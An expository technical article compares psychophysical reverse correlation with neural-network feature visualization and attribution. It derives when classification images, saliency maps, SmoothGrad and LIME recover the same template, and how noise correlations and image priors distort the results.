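# What psychophysical reverse correlation teaches about the validity of feature visualization

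## What do reverse correlation, feature visualization and attribution each measure?

Reverse correlation is a tool from psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. It estimates what drives an observer's responses by relating them to random variation in the stimulus. Feature visualization and attribution serve much the same purpose for artificial neural networks. Feature visualization synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, while attribution maps how much each part of a given image contributed to the network's output. All three methods produce a picture that can easily be read as showing what the observer or network looks for.

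Reverse correlation, feature visualization and attribution all try to find out which properties of images an observer's responses depend on. The observer may be a person, a neuron, a whole network or one piece of a network. We can't ask a neuron which properties matter, and even a person who can tell a slightly raised line from a level one usually can't say which patches of the screen they used to decide. Testing every image is also impossible, because there are about 10²³⁶ possible images of just 28 by 28 pixels, even if each pixel is either black or white.

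The reasoning behind all three methods starts from the linear observer, a model simpler than almost any observer worth studying. A linear observer has one fixed weight for each pixel. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds up the products and responds "yes" when the total passes a criterion. The set of weights is the observer's template. A template has one number per pixel, so one can print it as an image that is bright where extra light pushes the response towards "yes", dark where it pushes towards "no" and grey where light makes no difference.

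### A reverse correlation experiment, step by step

*Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) describes a 1996 experiment that illustrates the procedure. The task tested vernier acuity, the ability to see whether two line segments line up. Two short horizontal lines sat side by side, with the left one fixed and the right one either level with it or one pixel higher.

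On each trial, the computer picks one of the two displays, level (signal 0) or raised (signal 1). It then draws a random number for every pixel, adds this noise field to the display and shows the sum. The observer answers "level" (response 0) or "raised" (response 1). The computer stores the signal, the answer and the noise field.

After many trials the experimenter sorts the noise fields into four bins, one for each pairing of signal and response. Two of the bins hold correct answers and two hold errors. Write a₀₁ for the average noise field over all trials with signal 0 and response 1, and likewise for the other three. The classification image is then

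C = (a₀₁ − a₀₀) + (a₁₁ − a₁₀)

For each of the two signals, the calculation subtracts the average noise that went with "level" from the average noise that went with "raised". It then adds the two differences.

To see why this works, suppose extra light at one pixel makes the answer "raised" more likely. Trials where the noise brightens that pixel then land in the "raised" bins slightly more often. The average noise at that pixel is therefore above zero in the "raised" bins and below zero in the "level" bins, and the difference is positive. A pixel in a far corner that doesn't affect the answer is brightened equally often in every bin, so its average approaches zero as trials accumulate. Any trace of a line in the result comes from the observer, because the averages include only the noise and not the lines themselves.

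A shorter version sorts trials by response alone and subtracts the average noise for one response from the average noise for the other. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that correlating noise with response gives exactly this difference when the noise has mean zero and the observer favors neither response.

Ahumada acknowledges that parts of the original method were guesswork. The averages from the error trials looked clearer than those from the correct trials, so Ahumada combined averages rather than sums, which gives the rarer errors as much weight as the correct answers. The later analysis shows that the error averages are clearer because rare errors occur only when the noise is unusual, so the average noise on those trials is further from zero. It also shows that the simple formula is nearly optimal when both signals are equally frequent and equally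 prone to error. Otherwise, the signal that appears more often or produces more errors should have more weight.

In the vernier experiment, an ideal observer would put weight only on the right-hand side, since the left line carries no information. The actual observer, who ran 1,600 trials, had weights on both sides, and the image of those weights was blurrier than the optics of the eye would predict. The percentage of correct answers would not have revealed this pattern. Ahumada attributes it to uncertainty about position, because an observer who isn't sure exactly where the lines are has to compare one with the other.

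People also add noise of their own, called internal noise, so someone shown the same noisy image twice will sometimes answer differently. Ahumada models it as a criterion that varies from trial to trial with variance γ², on a scale where the experimenter's noise contributes a variance of 1 to the decision. The experimenter's share of the total variance is then α² = 1/(1 + γ²). At given error rates, internal noise multiplies all four expected averages by α, which makes the classification image fainter without changing its pattern. If the two sources are equally strong, α is about 0.71, and the experimenter needs roughly twice as many trials for the same clarity. Experimenters can measure internal noise by repeating the same noise samples and counting how often the answers agree.

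Reverse correlation takes many trials. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* (2013), Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues had three listeners each judge 10,000 noisy recordings of "aba" or "ada". They kept adjusting the level of the speech so that about 75% of answers were right, because the method needs noise that causes some errors without reducing listeners to guessing. A network with fixed weights normally has no internal noise or fatigue, and Borji and Lin could run one million noise images through a small digit classifier.

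### From taped tones to spiking neurons

The method began in 1965, when Ahumada was a graduate student who needed a thesis topic. The laboratory's heads suggested tape-recording the stimuli in a tone-detection experiment and searching the recordings for whatever correlated with the listeners' answers. The tones were too faint to show up in the digitized tapes. Ahumada narrowed the band of the noise, switched it on only when a tone might be present, and played the same tape repeatedly to average out the listeners' own variability. The ratings followed the energy in a very narrow band of frequencies on trials with a tone, but a wider band predicted them better on trials without one.

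No single linear filter behaves like that. In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell replaced the tape with computer-generated sounds and regressed the average ratings on the energy of each frequency component. The weights again differed between trials with and without a tone, and some were negative. Ahumada read both results as signs of several linear channels whose outputs combine nonlinearly. So the linear theory that justifies a classification image had failed a test in hearing about 25 years before the vernier experiment brought the method to vision.

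The technique still spread. In *Classification images*, Murray (2011) reviewed the previous fifteen years of visual work and described the technique as widely used. By then, researchers had added statistical tests, priors that reduce the number of quantities to estimate, procedures for more than two responses, and ways to look for nonlinearities. They had applied it to spatial vision, perceptual organization and visual search.

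Physiologists had meanwhile developed the same idea for single neurons. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace it to work on hearing by de Boer and Kuyper in 1968. The experimenter presents random stimuli to a neuron, records its spikes (brief electrical pulses), and adds up the stimuli that came just before each spike. The method is called "reverse" because it works back from spikes to stimuli. This is quicker than working forward from every stimulus, since moments without a spike add nothing to the sum. In 1975 Erich Sutter did this for the visual cortex of a cat with almost no computation. Sutter recorded the position of a moving dot on one tape and the spikes on another, then played the tapes back with a short delay between them and let each spike trigger a camera, so that the repeated exposures added up on the film.

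The usual name for the result is the spike-triggered average:

A = (1/N) Σ sₙ

Here N is the number of spikes and sₙ is the stimulus that preceded spike n. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) interpret this average using a linear-nonlinear model, in which the neuron applies one template to the stimulus and a fixed nonlinear function turns the result into a firing rate. With suitable noise, the average recovers the template for many, but not all, such functions. The classification image applies the same calculation to a person's answers, contrasting two responses instead of spikes and silence.

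### Synthesizing an image for one unit

A typical image classifier is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result for a given image is the neuron's activation.

As Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes*, some authors use "unit" to mean a single neuron, while others mean a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image. Here, the word covers both, along with a class output or a learned direction (a weighted combination of many neurons), as long as the activation is expressed as a single number.

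Feature visualization uses the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the image. For a given image, the gradient has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes all these numbers in a single backward pass. Unlike training, feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

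Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the idea under the name activation maximization. If h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for image x, they look for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

that is, the image that activates the unit most among all images with the same overall magnitude ρ. They begin with random pixels, compute the gradient, move the image a small step in that direction, rescale it to the typical magnitude of the training images, and repeat until the activation stops rising. For a unit in the first layer, where they take the activation to be the weighted sum itself, the answer is simply the unit's own set of weights, up to scale. In deeper layers nothing guarantees a single answer. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of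 natural images, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern. These were small networks on simple data, so one shouldn't lean on that too heavily.

A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), writes the problem without the limit on magnitude. For a linear unit, that version has no solution, because raising the contrast of the image can increase the weighted sum without limit. The optimization always needs some constraint or penalty on the image. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared magnitude of the image. They also maximized the raw score for a class rather than its probability, since an optimizer can raise the probability of "goose" by making every other class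 less likely.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) produced the pictures that most people now associate with the method. When they used plain gradient ascent on GoogLeNet, a much deeper network, they got images full of fine-grained noise to which the network responded strongly. To make the images legible, they changed the coordinates in which the optimizer moves, and they shifted, scaled and rotated the image slightly at each of 2,560 steps. Such constraints make up an image prior, which steers the result towards natural-looking pictures, so the result partly reflects the prior as well as the network.

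Olah and colleagues argue that synthesizing images by optimization, unlike collecting the photographs that excite a unit most, separates the causes of the unit's behavior from things that merely accompany those causes. If every photograph that excites a unit shows a boat on water, we can't tell from them whether the hull or the water matters, but an optimizer can draw one without the other. White noise has the same advantage because its value at each pixel is independent of its value at every other.

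### Mapping one image

Attribution begins with an existing image. The same paper by Simonyan and colleagues contains an early, very simple version. It starts from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image, w the weights and b a constant. The size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but near a particular image I₀ one can approximate its score by a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the score at I₀. The absolute values of the gradient at each pixel (for a color image, the largest of the three color channels), arranged as a picture, form an attribution map called a saliency map. Its largest values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

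Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used the maps to seed a color-based segmentation of each photograph, drew a box around the result, and entered the boxes in a 2013 object localization contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning method, which was trained on object locations, and 50.0% for a fully supervised method the same group had entered the year before. This is decent evidence that the gradient tends to be large on or near the object. But the segmentation step accounts for some of this accuracy, because it fills in parts of the object that the map misses. A map can also fall on the right object without showing what about the object raised the score.

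According to Geirhos and colleagues, the two network methods differ in scope: attribution tries to explain the response to an individual image, while feature visualization tries to explain a unit's general sensitivity. Where the images come from matters just as much. A classification image averages over thousands of random disturbances of a display the experimenter chose. Feature visualization optimizes an image until the activation is high, and the result is often far from any photograph. A saliency map records the slope of the activation at one photograph. For an observer that consists of a single template, all three methods produce the same picture apart from scale, and apart from sign where the saliency map takes absolute values. For a more complicated observer, there is no general reason to expect the pictures to match.

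### Three claims that a picture may support

Suppose feature visualization produces a picture full of wheels for some unit. We might conclude that the picture activates the unit, that the unit responds to wheels in natural images, or that the network uses wheels to compute an output such as "car". People easily move from one of these claims to another, partly because the word "detects" covers all three.

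You can test whether the image drives the unit by feeding it to the network and reading the unit's activation. Erhan and colleagues also tested each unit's pattern on the other units. The patterns were mostly specific to the units they were made for, which rules out the possibility that they would excite any unit.

A claim about how a unit responds to natural images has to be tested on natural images. Google Research's announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), described the synthesized pictures as showing what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects, from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. The full article is more cautious and includes a unit whose picture had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues had the optimizer produce several different pictures for that unit, some had no eyes, and they revised their guess to fur.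 The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. Another unit responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. So even an accurate picture of what activates a unit can suggest the wrong feature, or only one of several. Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which a unit's synthesized picture is completely unrelated to the photographs that activate it.

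A still stronger claim is that the network uses the feature to compute its output. A unit may respond reliably to wheels in photographs even though the score for "car" hardly depends on that unit. Testing the claim requires tracing the unit's influence on the output, for instance by changing its activation and observing the score. In 2018, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that the group's own 2017 pictures had not shown how the neurons "actually connect to what the network does in practice".

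Psychophysicists faced the same difficulty. In 1998 Beard and Ahumada used classification images to study how people do the vernier task. One theory held that people judge orientation through filters tuned to tilted lines, and the other that they measure the local position of each line. Both theories could account for the classification images from lines that touched.

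## When do the three methods recover the same template?

For an observer with one template, the three methods can be proved to agree in a few lines of mathematics, provided the noise is white and Gaussian. In such noise, each pixel's value is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Correlated or non-Gaussian noise can distort the result. By the same mathematics, when the observer has no single template, the classification image is an average of slopes, which machine-learning researchers compute under other names.

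### From two averages to a covariance

Take the shorter version of the classification image, C, which subtracts the average noise on "no" trials from the average noise on "yes" trials. Let n be the noise field, r the response (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and p the proportion of "yes" responses. Write E[n | yes] for the average noise over a very long run of "yes" trials. Over all trials together the noise averages to zero, so

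p E[n | yes] + (1 − p) E[n | no] = 0

and the "no" average is just the "yes" average with its sign reversed and its contrast changed. The covariance of noise and response is positive at pixels where brighter noise tends to go with "yes". Because r is zero on every "no" trial, this covariance equals p E[n | yes]. Putting both facts into the definition of C gives

C = E[n | yes] − E[n | no] = cov(n, r) / (p(1 − p))

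The divisor is the same for every pixel, so it affects the contrast of the image but not its pattern. This derivation, done for this report, also covers observers that favor one response and assumes nothing about how they reach it. Ahumada's four-bin formula adds two such covariances, one for each signal, each with its own divisor.

### Why one template gives one picture

If the response depends only on the weighted sum w·n, where w is the observer's template and n is the noise field, then the average noise before a spike points along w. Chichilnisky (2001) proved this by symmetry in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*. Each noise field is a point in a space with one axis per pixel. White Gaussian noise favors no direction in this space, so all noise fields of the same magnitude are equally likely. Every noise field therefore has an equally likely mirror image on the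 other side of the line through w. Both have the same weighted sum, so the observer responds to them in the same way. When we average the two, the parts perpendicular to w cancel and only the part along w remains.

The nonlinear function that follows the template can take almost any form, including a threshold, so the method still works with yes-or-no answers. The average fails if the observer responds equally to a pattern and its negative, because the parts along w then cancel too. For one such unit, *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives a correlation of only 0.061 between the average and the true filter. The average never recovers the scale of w because, as Chichilnisky points out, doubling the template and halving the sensitivity of the nonlinear function leaves every response unchanged.

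Borji and Lin fed a million random patterns into convolutional networks, averaged the patterns according to the responses of single neurons, and compared the resulting filters with the networks' learned weights. They describe the two as exactly the same, but they must mean visually the same, because a finite sample always leaves some random error.

The gradient recovers w more directly, since for a linear score it equals w at every image. But we have to take the gradient of the score rather than of the yes-or-no answer. The answer jumps at the criterion and is constant on either side, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

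The methods also have to be applied to the same quantity. A classifier might compute one linear score for "cat", with template w₁, and another for "dog", with template w₂, and pick the higher. Its choice depends on the difference between the scores, so the classification image, made by averaging noise by response, recovers w₁ − w₂. The gradient of the "cat" score is w₁ alone. If whiskers raise both scores equally, they appear in the gradient but not in the classification image. Both pictures are correct, but someone who compared them without noticing this difference could think the methods disagree about the classifier.

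For feature visualization, write the score as w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the template. With the image's magnitude fixed at ρ, the only thing left to choose is the angle, and the score is highest when θ is zero. The answer is

x* = ρ w / ‖w‖

which is the template again, at a contrast that the experimenter chose. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) makes this argument for units in the first layer and adds that an activation function that always rises with the weighted sum doesn't move the maximum. A penalty works just as well for a linear score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) subtracts λ‖x‖² from the quantity to maximize. For a linear score, the best image is then w/(2λ), so λ sets the contrast and leaves the pattern alone.

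### A ball keeps the weights and a box keeps only their signs

Both of these constraints treat all directions equally. The images that satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ ρ form a ball in pixel space. But each real pixel has a darkest and a brightest value, and the images within those limits form a box. Replacing the ball with the box changes the answer even for a linear observer with two pixels.

Let w = (2, 1), so the first pixel matters twice as much as the second. On a ball of radius 1, the maximizing image is (0.89, 0.45), which keeps the two-to-one ratio. Now let each pixel range from −1 to 1 instead. The value of one pixel no longer limits the other, so each takes the end of its range that raises the score. The maximizing image is (1, 1), and the two pixels look equally important. In general, the maximizing image under this constraint is +1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative.

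In larger images the damage depends on how unequal the weights are. The cosine of the angle between the template and its signs measures their similarity, with 1 meaning identical patterns. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine is about 0.80, and the picture would still be recognizable. If 100 of 10,000 pixels have strong, equal weights and the rest have weights near zero, the cosine falls to about 0.1, because the 9,900 nearly irrelevant pixels now have full contrast. These figures, like the previous example, come from direct calculation, not a published experiment.

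The result also depends on when the optimizer stops. Suppose it starts from grey (0, 0), moves along the gradient in small steps and clips any pixel that leaves the box. For w = (2, 1), the image first reaches (1, 0.5), an exact copy of the template at lower contrast. The first pixel is then clipped at 1 while the second keeps increasing, until the image becomes (1, 1). *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes stopping either after a set number of steps or once the activation reaches a chosen threshold. Under a box constraint, two people who follow that description could get different images for the same linear unit.

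### A classification image is an average slope

Without a single template, the symmetry argument no longer applies, because two noise fields with the same weighted sum may lead to different responses. A result from statistics called Stein's lemma takes its place. Let f(x) be the response to image x. For a network unit, f is the activation, and for a person it is the probability of answering "yes". Let x₀ be the base image to which the experimenter adds noise. Then

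cov(n, f(x₀ + n)) = σ² E[∇f(x₀ + n)]

where ∇f is the gradient. The left side is what reverse correlation estimates from responses. The right side is the gradient averaged over all the noisy images.

The proof for one pixel starts from the slope of the bell curve g(n), which is g′(n) = −(n/σ²) g(n). The covariance is the integral of n f g, and substituting for n g gives −σ² times the integral of f g′. Integrating by parts moves the derivative to f and flips the sign, giving σ² times the integral of f′ g. That integral is the average slope of f. The bell curve falls towards zero fast enough that the boundary terms vanish, provided f doesn't grow too quickly. With many pixels, the same steps apply to each.

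Combining the lemma with the earlier formula for C gives

C = σ² / (p(1 − p)) × E[∇f(x₀ + n)]

So, apart from its contrast, a classification image is the average gradient of the probability of "yes" over the noisy images that the observer saw. If the observer uses a single template, every gradient points along w, so the classification image does too, which is Chichilnisky's result.

Neuroscientists can test a version of this without access to a neuron's internal gradient. Hong, Lundstrom and Fairhall (2008), in *Intrinsic gain modulation and adaptive neural coding*, showed that the spike-triggered average of a neuron's input current, summed over time and divided by σ², should equal the slope of the logarithm of the firing rate with respect to the mean current. One can measure the first by averaging the noise before spikes, and the second by raising the mean current slightly and counting spikes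 again. The two measurements matched well in simulations of two model neurons, one of which responds only to rapid changes in its input. This is good evidence that the relation holds in simulated neurons with realistic spiking.

### SmoothGrad and LIME compute the same thing

Machine learning researchers first averaged gradients to clean up saliency maps, which often look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that a network's gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. To show this, they moved gradually from a photograph to a slightly noisier copy that a person could not tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed substantially. They then added Gaussian noise to the photograph many times, computed the gradient for each noisy copy and averaged the results. Noise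 of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies brought little improvement.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. They acknowledged that the speckled maps might faithfully describe what the network does. By Stein's lemma, the smooth map measures the average slope in a neighborhood of the photograph. This is a different quantity from the slope at the photograph, not a cleaner measurement of it, and it may be more useful.

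A second method, LIME, begins from responses instead of gradients. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simpler model to those outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant called C-LIME, for continuous inputs. C-LIME draws the copies from a Gaussian distribution centered on the input and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It leaves out the original method's distance weights and its preference for explanations with few features. They proved that, with enough copies, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converge to

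Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. For white noise this is the covariance between each pixel and the output, divided by σ². The C-LIME half of the proof is the standard formula for regression weights, and the SmoothGrad half is Stein's lemma.

The same covariance appears in the formula for C. If f is the probability of "yes" and x₀ is the input to explain, the classification image, SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected pattern. Agarwal and colleagues proved this for SmoothGrad and C-LIME; the extension to classification images is an inference from the formulas above. Borji and Lin come close to this extension starting from the spike-triggered average, which they note is equivalent to a least-squares regression when corrected for any correlations in the noise.

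Three conditions limit this equivalence:

- Agarwal and colleagues state Stein's lemma for functions that have a slope almost everywhere. A hard threshold fits that wording, yet its average slope is zero and its classification image isn't. The lemma needs a function without jumps. Networks made of weighted sums and rectifiers have kinks but no jumps, and a person's internal noise usually smooths the probability of "yes". For a function that does jump, one can average the response over the noise first and take the gradient of that average with respect to the base image, and the result then holds.
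- The signs have to stay in until the end. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that averaging the absolute values of the gradients no longer gives the gradient of any smoothed network. A pixel whose slope is +1 on half the noisy copies and −1 on the other half gets a value of 1 in the absolute version, but zero in a classification image.
- The result concerns averages over unlimited samples. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed after about 100 noisy copies, but these were small networks with at most 15 input features. Photographs have many thousands of pixels.

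### The slope here, the average slope and the highest point

For a nonlinear observer, the slope at one image, the average slope and the location of a maximum need not match. An invented observer with only two pixels, a and b, shows how far apart these can be. Let its activation be

f = a + b³/3

and let the base image be grey, with a = b = 0.

For a two-pixel image (a, b), the function a + b³/3 has gradient (1, b²). At the grey image (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so a saliency map shows only the first pixel. Over white noise with variance σ², the average gradient is (1, σ²), so reverse correlation weights the two pixels equally when σ = 1. Feature visualization restricted to a circle of radius 3 returns roughly (0.34, 2.98), which is almost entirely the second pixel. Each picture accurately shows what its method measures, but treating each one as "the template" would give three incompatible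 accounts of this very simple function.

The average slope also depends on the noise level. At σ = 0.1 it is (1, 0.01), close to the saliency map, while at σ = 3 it is (1, 9), close to the maximizing image. Hong and colleagues describe a similar rotation in model neurons that respond to several features, whereas the average for a neuron with one filter keeps the same shape at every noise level. More noise also makes SmoothGrad steadier. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the expected explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance between nearby inputs, where G is the largest gradient of the function. Doubling σ halves that limit, but the explanation then describes a wider neighborhood and reflects the input itself less closely.

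*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that maximization is also generally a non-convex problem, so gradient ascent may find only a local maximum, a point from which every small step lowers the activation. In the two-pixel example, ascent in small steps around the circle reaches the true maximum from just under half of all starting points. From about another 29%, it stops at (3, 0), where only the first pixel is present and the activation is about a third of the maximum. The agreement between Erhan and colleagues' random starts suggests that local maxima may be less of a problem for real units than for this one.

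### What each answer costs

Even when the methods recover the same template, they require vastly different amounts of work. The easiest case for reverse correlation is a linear observer with no internal noise who says "yes" on half the trials and gives d pixels weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. The calculation below gives the number of trials, N, needed for the expected value at a pixel to be as large as its random error. It is derived from first principles and is not a published figure.

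On "yes" trials, the noise along the template comes from the upper half of a bell curve, whose mean is √(2/π) σ, or about 0.80σ. Spread over d pixels, that is √(2/π) σ/√d at each one. The "no" trials give the same value with the opposite sign, so subtracting doubles it. As for the random error, each average covers N/2 trials and has a variance of about 2σ²/N at each pixel. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 4σ²/N, or a standard deviation of 2σ/√N. Dividing the expected value by this error gives

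signal-to-noise ratio per pixel = √(2N / (πd))

which equals one when N = πd/2. At that point about 16% of pixels still have the wrong sign, and the cosine between the estimated picture and the template is about 0.71. A ratio of three takes nine times as many trials and raises the cosine to about 0.95.

| Image | Values per image (d) | Trials for a ratio of 1 | Trials for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
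| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 1,200 | 11,000 |
| 64 × 64, grey | 4,096 | 6,400 | 58,000 |
| 224 × 224, color | 150,528 | 236,000 | 2.1 million |

At one trial every two seconds, 236,000 trials would take a person about 131 hours. Internal noise as strong as the experimenter's noise would double that. Uneven responses also increase the number of trials needed, from about 1.6d to about 14d if the observer says "yes" on only 1% of them. But if the observer uses only k pixels, with equal weights, those pixels reach the same ratio after πk/2 trials, however large the rest of the image is. This helps explain how Ahumada got a usable picture from 1,600 trials with two short lines.

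Estimates from real neurons require far more data than this ideal case. Schwartz and colleagues note that the error depends on the number of spikes per stimulus dimension, and that experiments in the primary visual cortex typically needed at least 100 spikes per dimension. Those experiments recovered several filters for each neuron, which is a harder task and explains part of the difference.

Recovering a template takes fewer trials with a network, because we can read its activation instead of a yes-or-no answer. This lowers the number of trials needed for a ratio of one from πd/2 to about d. If the unit is exactly linear and has no constant term, d independent readings determine all d weights exactly, since they form d equations in d unknowns. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient in one backward pass, whatever the size of the image.

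Gradients keep their advantage when the aim is an average slope, because each gradient carries information about every pixel, while each response is a single number. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a sample size growing with the logarithm of d is enough for SmoothGrad, and one growing with d times that logarithm is enough for C-LIME. These are upper limits on the samples needed, and their experiments needed far fewer. Even reverse correlation is practical when the observer is a network, since Borji and Lin could process a million noise images of 32 by 32 pixels in about two minutes on one graphics processor. But anyone who can see only a network's final labels has no gradient to average, and needs as many trials as a psychophysicist would with an equally consistent person.

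## How does the choice of noise or image prior change the picture?

The proofs that the three methods agree used white Gaussian noise, which has the same variance in every direction in pixel space. Experimenters often use other kinds of noise. Medical imaging researchers want to reproduce the texture of the noise in real scans, and face researchers get better results with noise that can alter a face than with fine static. Feature visualization doesn't need noise, but it nearly always needs an image prior. For a linear unit, one of the most common priors distorts the picture in the same way that correlated noise distorts a classification image.

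### Correlated noise makes ignored pixels look important

Noise is correlated when the value at one pixel helps to predict the value at another. Blurring white noise has this effect, because neighboring pixels then share some of the same random numbers. The covariance matrix Σ has each pixel's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of pixels elsewhere. For Gaussian noise of this kind, Stein's lemma becomes

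cov(n, f(x₀ + n)) = Σ E[∇f(x₀ + n)]

If the observer has a single template w, every gradient points along w, so the raw average points along Σw.

Take two pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and an observer with w = (1, 0), who uses only the first pixel. Then

Σw = (1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, 0.9 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0.9)

The second pixel looks almost as important as the first, although changing it alone would never change an answer. It appears in the average only because it tends to be bright when the first pixel is bright. Running more trials doesn't help, because the average converges to (1, 0.9).

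Multiplying the average by the inverse of Σ, a step called whitening, gives back (1, 0). Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, note that the full regression formula includes this correction. Many studies use a shorter formula that leaves it out, on the assumption that pixels are nearly uncorrelated over many trials. That assumption holds for white noise, but for blurred noise it fails however long the experiment runs. (The whitening in the paper's title is a different procedure. It removes chance resemblances between the noise fields of different trials, to make experiments with white noise more efficient.)

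Whitening amplifies random error. In the two-pixel example, the sum of the pixels has a variance of 3.8, but their difference has a variance of only 0.2. The pixels therefore rarely differ clearly, and we depend on the trials where they do to tell whether the observer uses one pixel or both. After whitening, the error at the ignored pixel has 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times the variance it would have with white noise of the same contrast, so the experiment needs about 5.3 times as many trials to match that precision.

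Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues ran into this problem with simulated lung scans in *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* (2023). Six people saw two noisy lesions side by side and picked the one with a sign of malignancy, such as a slightly larger radius. Each person judged 2,000 pairs in each of 24 conditions. Some conditions used a smoothing filter that removed much of the fine-grained noise. To whiten the results, they divided the noise at each spatial frequency (each level of detail) by its average power. Where the filter had left almost no noise, this meant dividing by a number close to zero. The classification images from the heavily smoothed conditions varied more, which they attribute to the whitening.

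Suppressing high frequencies and anything far from the center steadied the images, and some measurements were also averaged over all angles around the center. This is reasonable for round lesions, but it builds an assumption about the template into the final picture, so correcting for the noise reintroduced an image prior.

They also reanalyzed the same answers using the noise before smoothing. If the filter is a matrix A and the unsmoothed noise is m, the observer's weighted sum is w·(Am) = (Aᵀw)·m. The reanalysis therefore recovers Aᵀw, which counts the filter as part of the observer. In the ordinary classification images, observers put more weight on fine detail as the smoothing grew stronger. The reanalysis suggests that observers were largely undoing the filter. The same answers can produce two different images, depending on whether the experimenter counts the filter as part of the stimulus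 or part of the observer.

### A filter and a pattern answer different questions

An unwhitened picture isn't always a mistake. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) distinguish a filter from a pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from many sensors. A pattern shows how strongly that signal appears at each sensor. If w is the filter and Σ is the covariance of the data, the pattern is proportional to Σw.

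Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus a disturbance, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. The signal and the disturbance are independent, each with variance 1. The best filter is (1, −1), since subtracting the second sensor removes the disturbance. The second sensor gets a large weight even though it contains no signal at all. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so

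Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The pattern correctly locates the signal at the first sensor but does not show that the filter uses the second. This omission comes from failing to whiten, which in the earlier example made an ignored pixel appear.

Most questions about an observer's template are about predicting what happens when we change one input and leave the rest alone, which requires the filter. We need the pattern when we want to find the source of a brain signal.

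Whitening matters most when the observer is good at the task. The best template for telling two known images apart in correlated Gaussian noise is w = Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the noise covariance and Δ is the difference between the images. Without whitening, an experimenter would get Σw = Δ, a clean picture of the difference. The experiment would look very successful, but the result would not show how the observer had adapted to the noise.

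### Feature visualization can produce the same distortion

Olah and colleagues made their pictures legible partly by optimizing Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Each coefficient controls a striped pattern of one frequency and orientation. A fixed scale boosts the low frequencies, and an inverse Fourier transform turns the result into pixels. The whole operation is x = Tz, where z is the list of coefficients, T is a matrix and x is the image.

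For a linear unit with score w·x, the gradient with respect to z is Tᵀw. A step of size η along it changes z by ηTᵀw, so it changes the image by

Δx = η T Tᵀ w

The matrix T Tᵀ is the covariance that images would have if z were white noise with variance 1. If the scales match the statistics of natural images, T Tᵀ is the covariance Σ of natural images, and the image moves along Σw. A psychophysicist would get the same picture by adding noise with natural statistics and leaving the average unwhitened.

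Scales are commonly set inversely proportional to frequency, which makes the step inversely proportional to frequency squared. A pattern with 2 cycles across the image then grows 400 times as fast as one with 40 cycles, even if the unit weights them equally.

Olah and colleagues call the change of coordinates preconditioning, and point out that it alters the optimizer's path without moving the maxima. But a linear unit has no maximum until we limit the image, and if we limit the magnitude of z instead of x, the maximum also lies along Σw. In a deep network with many local maxima, the path also determines which one the optimizer reaches. The calculation above is for plain gradient ascent, and Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each coordinate, wouldn't follow Σw exactly.

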